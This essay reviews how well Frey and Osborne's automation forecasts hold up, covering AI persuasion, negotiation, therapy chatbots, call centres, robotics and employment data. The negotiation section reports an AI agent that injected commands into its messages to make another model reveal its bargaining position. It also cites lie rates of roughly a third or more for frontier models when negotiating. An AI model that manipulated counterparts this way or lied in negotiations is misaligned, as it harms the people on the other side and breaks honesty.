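We know less about persuasion between people who can see each other. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found chatbots no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found newer chatbots more persuasive than such videos, but a person in a video can't answer questions or respond to a viewer's expressions.

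### Negotiation

A negotiator has to create value as well as claim it. If a job candidate cares most about location and the recruiter cares most about the start date, each can give way on the other's priority and both end up better off. They then still have to divide the gain. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, measured how much value a deal creates with

Efficiency = [(u₁ − b₁) + (u₂ − b₂)] / P\*

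where u is what the deal is worth to each side, b is what that side would get by walking away, and P\* is the largest total gain that any deal could produce. In a job-offer exercise, pairs of students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school averaged 0.874. Two copies of GPT-5 bargaining with each other reached 0.960, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 only 0.800. Claude's score rose to 0.903 when Zhu and colleagues added software that helped it keep track of the other side's preferences and plan its moves.

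They also had students negotiate against GPT-5 over the price of a property and over a job. The students had just received extra instruction in the strategies needed for the job exercise, but overall GPT-5 matched or exceeded the human standard. As in the persuasion experiments, everyone typed, and the talks lasted at most six rounds.

An AI negotiator's manner affects the outcome even when the other side is also an AI. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for AI negotiators and ran about 120,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals and left the other side more satisfied, but got worse terms in those deals. Dominant agents got better terms. These results roughly match theories of human negotiation.

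The agent that claimed the most value slipped commands into its messages that made the other model reveal its bargaining position, a trick that would not work on a person. Its counterparts were among the least satisfied in the competition. The agent with the best overall results prepared thoroughly by working through its own priorities, its limits and the other side's likely aims. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and people had written their strategies, so the competition is better evidence that a machine can carry out a social strategy than that it can devise one.

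AI agents seem to be weak at devising a negotiating strategy. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents given information about the other side's preferences used it accurately in their reasoning from early on. But the agents didn't reliably ask for something they valued in return for their concessions, and the opening offers largely determined the final deal. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models were cautious and accepted most offers, while human players made strategic concessions influenced by ideas of fairness. Honesty is another problem. Zhu and colleagues put the lie rate at about 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and lying could badly hurt a company that has to deal with the same supplier again next year.

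AI agents can already negotiate small one-off deals. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic set up a classifieds marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office, with AI agents acting for both buyers and sellers. The agents closed 186 deals in a week for a total of just over $4,000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. The deals averaged about $22, so a bad bargain cost little.

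### Care

A text program can offer emotional support, though it can't help anyone out of bed. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half of them used it for four weeks while the other half waited. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with the chatbot and by 2.6 without it. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients in other research had rated theirs with human therapists.

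The trial shows that a chatbot can do much better than a waiting list, which is what many people with depression get. Nobody in the trial saw a therapist instead, so it doesn't show that Therabot is as good as one. Staff also monitored the conversations for signs of danger, so Therabot was not used entirely on its own.

People value the same words less when they think a machine wrote them. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies about emotional situations in their own lives. Participants who were told that a human had written the replies found them more empathic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care rather than understanding.

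For persuasion, the AI label can be an advantage. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an AI. Some knew it was an AI and others believed it was human. Those who knew argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind, and it persuaded them more. Together these experiments suggest that people's reactions to AI depend on what they want from it, rather than simply on dislike. Someone who wants comfort partly wants another person to care, which a machine can't provide however well it phrases its reply. That limit may not matter to someone who only wants advice on when to exercise.

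### The retreat to face-to-face trust

Frey and Osborne had already given up part of their forecast before most of these experiments. In their 2023 reappraisal, they wrote that "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated." They expected companies to start by automating transactional dealings, where neither side seeks a lasting relationship. They noted that Amazon gave large brands such as Nestlé a human account manager but used AI to press for better terms on smaller contracts.

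Frey and Osborne expected people to keep handling longstanding relationships, partly because AI was unreliable. A company would not want to risk losing an important customer by using a chatbot that regularly made things up. They also argued that people build trust in person, which a language model cannot do because it has no body. Some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and Frey and Osborne thought personal relationships probably help. When venture capitalists had to work remotely during the pandemic, they made up for the missing personal impressions by relying on partners they already knew.

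The 2023 rule about remote tasks replaces the original bottleneck with a narrower one. In 2013 Frey and Osborne argued that computers lacked social intelligence even in pure text, and the O\*NET variables for negotiation and persuasion don't distinguish between a meeting and an exchange of emails. They even argued against treating personal contact as a safeguard. The economist Alan Blinder had counted jobs as impossible to offshore, or move to other countries, if they required face-to-face communication or a particular location. Frey and Osborne wrote that automation would probably go further than offshoring, because self-service technology had already taken over much of the work of cashiers, who deal with customers face to face and work at a particular location. The 2023 rule is close to Blinder's rule for offshoring.

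The narrower claim is easier to defend, because nearly all the experiments above involve typed conversations between strangers and provide little evidence about what happens between people who meet regularly. But it also applies to far fewer jobs, since much selling, advising and bargaining is done by phone or in writing.

The social intelligence category also combines tasks that machines do badly with tasks that customers would rather have a person do. Engineers may make machines more reliable, but a preference for people isn't an engineering bottleneck. In the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, AI wrote both the replies labelled as human and those labelled as AI, so a better model would not by itself remove the penalty for the AI label. This preference can last long after machines are able to do the job, but it protects workers only if customers get to choose and will pay more for a person.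 Someone phoning about a refund may want to talk to a person, for example, but the company decides who answers.

### Call centres and counselling

The 2013 scores for probability of computerisation vary widely among jobs that involve dealing with people. Telemarketers scored 0.99, customer service representatives 0.55 and mental health counsellors 0.0048.

The score for telemarketers was a good prediction about the technology, even though they persuade people for a living. They follow a script, speak to strangers and rarely need the customer's trust beyond one conversation. Of the main weaknesses of AI in the experiments, only live speech and getting people to listen matter much in telemarketing, and human telemarketers struggle to get people to listen too.

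Frey and Osborne's text suggested that customer service was easier to automate than their score implied. They cited a company whose speech-recognition software was said to save 60 to 80% of the cost of an outsourced call centre. In a 2023 article they went further, predicting that call centre operators, telemarketers and travel agents would "vanish". The article also cited a study in which an AI assistant made customer service agents 14% more productive, with novices gaining most. With that gain, an employer could handle the same number of enquiries with about 12% fewer agents.

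So far the decline is smaller than that. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

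The Philippines, one of the main destinations for this work, has seen no such fall. Its industry association says contact centres and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). The association represents the industry and counts more than call centres, so its figure doesn't contradict the global one. Employers in rich countries may also be moving some calls abroad while they automate others, so AI may not account for all the early losses there. The 2023 forecast looks right about the direction of change for call centres, but they are not close to "vanishing".

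Counsellors are a harder case, because their very low automation score rested on a claim about what machines can do that now looks much weaker. Models do well on written tests of emotional understanding, and the Therabot trial suggests that some people with depression benefit from talking to a chatbot. Counsellors are still protected partly by the preference for a human and partly by the need for somebody to take responsibility when a client is in danger. The preference may weaken when the human costs far more and has a waiting list of several months. But many users of a therapy chatbot might otherwise never have seen a counsellor, so the chatbot can provide a lot of care without taking anyone's job.

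## Physical work and the order in which jobs were expected to go

In 2013 Frey and Osborne expected robots to do badly where objects and surroundings vary. Factories have used robots for decades, but those robots mostly repeat the same movements on identical parts in a fixed place. Software could recognise simple shapes, but it had trouble identifying objects and their properties in a cluttered scene. Most homes are full of irregular objects and narrow spaces that block wheeled machines. Supermarkets, warehouses, airports and hospitals are easier for robots because their designers had to make room for large wheeled objects.

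Poor perception also makes robots bad at handling things. A robot has to plan a series of movements to get an object from one place to another, and it would benefit from soft, flexible hands with a sense of touch. When it drops something, it has to notice and recover. Many jobs consist of small variations on one task, repeated thousands of times a day, and Frey and Osborne found that robots were too unreliable for this. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time fails about 30 times in 3,000 attempts, and somebody has to deal with each failure.

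### Changing the work instead of the robot

Employers can sometimes avoid these problems by simplifying the work. Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012, put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could determine their precise location. Builders can assemble parts of a house in a factory, where robots don't have to handle bad weather or an irregular site.

In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne pointed out that lamplighting was automated with electric street lights, not with a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. The first electric lights each had a switch that even a child could turn on, and later a substation controlled them all. An economist who looked only at which of a lamplighter's tasks a machine could do would have concluded that the job was safe from automation.

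This is a good argument, but it makes the forecast harder to test. A physical job can disappear while robots remain clumsy, and it is hard to predict which jobs someone will find a way to redesign. Redesign also works better for new things than for old ones. A builder can order a prefabricated bathroom, but a plumber who comes to fix a leak has to work with the existing pipes.

### Two waves and a plateau

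Frey and Osborne interpreted their 2013 scores as two waves of automation with a "technological plateau" between them. They expected the first wave to replace most workers in transport and logistics, most office support staff and most production workers, along with many people in services, sales and construction. Automation would then slow while engineers gradually improved machines' perception and manipulation, which were the main obstacles to automating installation, maintenance and repair jobs. Managers, teachers, health professionals, scientists and artists would be safe until a second wave, which depended on progress in creative and social intelligence.

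Scores also fell steeply as pay and education rose, so Frey and Osborne expected low-paid workers to be replaced first. This would have been a change from the previous few decades, when computers had mainly replaced people in the middle of the pay scale.

The paper's own averages give little support to the idea that physical difficulty causes the plateau. They show how much of each bottleneck variable the jobs in each risk group require:

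| O\*NET variable | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
| Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |

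Medium-risk jobs involve more cramped work than high-risk jobs, but they require slightly less dexterity of both kinds. If physical difficulty separated the two groups, medium-risk jobs should be more demanding on all these measures. The groups differ more in caring for others than in cramped work, though all these differences are small compared with the variation within each group.

Individual scores are even harder to reconcile with the argument about irregular objects. Restaurant cooks scored 0.96, landscaping and groundskeeping workers 0.95 and roofers 0.90, while plumbers scored 0.35 and electricians 0.15. The experts had labelled housekeeping cleaners as not automatable, which fits the paper's point about cluttered rooms, but their modelled score was 0.69, just below the high-risk range. If people are still mending roofs in 2033, that will be evidence that the bottleneck is real and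 the scores were wrong.

### Robotaxis

The 2013 paper placed driving outside the physical bottleneck. The experts labelled taxi drivers fully automatable, and the model put the job's probability of automation at 0.89. Frey and Osborne argued that a car could carry a detailed three-dimensional map of the road network, including how each road looked when it last snowed, and compare its sensor data with the map. The sensors could cover the road ahead and behind at the same time, without distraction, so they thought algorithms might drive more safely than people.

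Ten years later, Frey and Osborne were more cautious. They wrote that someone can delete a chatbot's made-up reference, but nobody can reverse a fatal crash, so a key bottleneck in automating perception and mobility was that "we cannot accept mistakes". They added that city streets produce too many rare events, such as a snowman in the middle of the road, for a training set to include them all. They thought AI would have to be robust, reliable and able to explain its decisions before it could be widely used in physical spaces. Until then, they expected automation to focus on structured places like warehouses, where mistakes do less harm.

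Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, have gone well beyond that. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, said in April 2025 that it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. In a September 2025 podcast interview with Frey, SuperDataScience's *AI, Automation and the Future of Work*, the host said he preferred Waymo's cars in San Francisco to an Uber and felt safer in them.

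The number of rides shows that passengers and regulators will accept a machine that sometimes makes mistakes, although one passenger's good experience is poor evidence of safety. Human drivers kill people too, so a driverless car can be worth having long before it is perfect. Frey made a similar point about lifts in the interview. Trade unions had once argued that people would not feel comfortable in a lift without an operator, although operators also made mistakes, some of them fatal. He expected trust in driverless cars to grow quickly as more people came across them.

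Robotaxis therefore support the 2013 view of driving and count against the 2023 one. They also fit the argument about simplification, because a company can map one city in detail and keep its cars there. Waymo, for example, was not available to the podcast host in Sydney.

The predicted timing fits less well. Frey and Osborne put transport in the first wave of automation and creative work in the second, but machines were doing a large amount of writing and programming while most taxis still had drivers. Language models had been writing essays and code for years when Frey said in the same interview that the automation of transport and logistics was "still just very much at the beginning".

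### Why robots have less to learn from

Language models could learn from a huge amount of text that people had already written for other reasons. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2023 that reading a model's training text would take a person a thousand lifetimes. Nobody has kept a comparable record of physical work. A film of a cook chopping an onion shows how her hands move but not how hard she grips the knife, and a robot's hand is built differently from hers.

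Developers can record the missing information by having people steer robots by remote control, but then each hour of experience takes an hour of somebody's time. A thousand robots working day and night would need 80 years to collect a thousand 80-year lifetimes of experience. This comparison is rough, because an hour of video and touch contains far more detail than an hour of reading, and a robot can start from a model that has already learned from text and images. But it gives some idea of why developers can't simply train robots the way they trained language models.

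Learning by trial and error is also more expensive for robots than for language models. A language model's failed attempts at a proof waste only computing power, but a robot that practises on wine glasses will break many of them. Simulation avoids the breakages, but Frey and Osborne warned that simulated data is useful only if the assumptions behind it are valid. A robot that has practised folding laundry in a simulator with unrealistic cloth may fail with a real shirt.

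Driving is easier to automate than cooking or cleaning for two reasons. Millions of people already drive, and a computer can record their steering and braking along with the footage from the car's cameras. A car also has to avoid touching the things around it, whereas a cook or a cleaner has to handle objects all day.

Robots have still improved a good deal. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describes Atlas, a humanoid robot that Boston Dynamics has developed with the Toyota Research Institute. A single model controls both its walking and its grasping, and it can recover after dropping an object without separate training for each task. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, can track and return a shuttlecock in badminton.

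Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that robots were bad at recovering from a dropped object. A demonstration of a robot doing this shows that it can, but not how often it fails, and reliability over thousands of repetitions was a large part of the original problem. Reliability is easier to achieve in warehouses, because the owner can standardise the shelves and boxes and keep people out of the way. Few families would reorganise their home to suit a robot. On this evidence, the physical bottleneck has lasted longer for handling objects than for driving.

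### The ranking against employment

If the 2013 scores gave the right order, one might expect high-risk jobs to shrink first. An early test, *Oops* (2022) by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, compared the scores with changes in US employment between 2013 and the end of 2021. The number of insurance underwriters, who scored 0.99, had grown by 16.4%, while the number of recreational therapists, who had the lowest score, had fallen by 8.9%. Occupations with higher scores did slightly worse overall, but the correlation between score and job growth was only −0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth.

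ITIF concluded that Frey and Osborne's forecast was wrong. But it read the 47% as the share of jobs that technology would probably eliminate within 20 years, which Frey and Osborne had not claimed, and it tested the forecast before the first decade was over. It also listed fashion models among the jobs with little chance of automation, though a year later Frey and Osborne cited computer-generated fashion models as one of their successful predictions.

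In a later comparison, covering 2019 to 2024, Broady and colleagues found that employment did worse in high-risk and medium-risk occupations than in low-risk ones, while pay rose in all three groups. The employment pattern roughly matches the order Frey and Osborne predicted, but it could have other causes. The pandemic hurt many low-paid service jobs, and an ageing population needs more health care, where most jobs scored as low risk.

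### Exposure to language models

Since 2023 economists have also ranked occupations by how much language models could affect them. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues (2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. They estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% at least half. Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed, whereas in Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking they were safer.

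Broady and colleagues used a newer measure by Tomlinson and others, which is based on what people do with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. It ranks writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service as highly exposed. Broady and colleagues note that Frey and Osborne had classified many of these jobs as relatively safe. Frey and Osborne did give writers and editors low probabilities of automation (0.038 and 0.055), but they gave retail salespeople 0.92, so the new ranking only partly reverses the old one. The two rankings differ most on manual work. Roofers and cooks were near the top in 2013, but a chatbot is little help with laying tiles or frying food.

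Occupations with high Copilot scores gained both jobs and pay overall between 2019 and 2024, so exposure does not necessarily mean replacement. But much of that period came before ChatGPT, and beginners can lose jobs even when total employment grows. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) summarises the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a steep fall in employment among young software developers. Across exposed occupations, which also include customer service, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025.

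Hamel and Zanini also cite a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring for entry-level jobs exposed to AI had begun to weaken before ChatGPT appeared. AI can't have caused the initial decline, though it may have worsened it later. If it did, it affected young software developers before roofers, although Frey and Osborne had given application developers a 0.042 probability of automation and roofers 0.90.

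Changes in employment are not a direct measure of what machines can do. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that ten years earlier Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than radiologists could. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. Radiologists also check scans against a patient's history, decide how urgent a case is and explain the results. In addition, an older population needs more scans. An occupation can also shrink without automation if employers move the work abroad or customers stop wanting it.

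Employment data are more informative alongside evidence of who or what is doing the work. Lamplighters disappeared while the streets stayed lit, so something else must have been lighting them. The number of driverless rides is therefore a better test of the forecast about taxis than the number of taxi drivers.

### What Frey has said since 2025

In the September 2025 interview, Frey revisited the three bottlenecks. He said that chatbots had made tremendous progress in social interaction, but he expected in-person communication to become more valuable as AI made everybody's writing more alike. He called a lot of what AI produces creative, and thought people still had an advantage in responding to new events. Robotics was advancing too, though more slowly than AI. He suggested that plumbers, electricians and gardeners might soon have higher status than lawyers, and that learning some manual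 skills could be a good idea.

This advice follows from the argument about unstructured places, but it contradicts the 2013 ranking. Law looked like the safer career in that ranking, which gave lawyers a 0.035 probability of computerisation and groundskeepers 0.95.

In January 2026 Frey told the World Economic Forum that improving AI by adding more data and computing power was coming to an end, and that further progress would need new ideas. He and Osborne had expected much the same in 2023, just before three years of rapid progress. Frey also said that AI was still unreliable in new situations, citing amateurs who had beaten leading Go programs by creating positions the programs had not encountered in training. This point has held up better, and it matters a great deal for robots working in home kitchens.

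Frey has also applied the 2023 argument about mistakes on streets to office work. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he writes that a chatbot that makes up a paragraph is merely annoying, but an AI agent that moves money or deletes a database can do real damage. When someone is accountable for the result, a person has to check the AI's work, and Frey calls this extra work a "verification tax". He expects AI's potential to remain limited until regulators, insurers and courts catch up. In *Carl Benedikt Frey* (Partridge, 2026), an interview published in November, he again argues that new technology does not necessarily raise productivity.

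These predictions are about how fast organisations will use AI, whereas the 2013 bottlenecks were about what engineers could build. The two are connected because a more reliable agent needs less checking. But even high reliability does not settle who pays when an agent loses a client's money.
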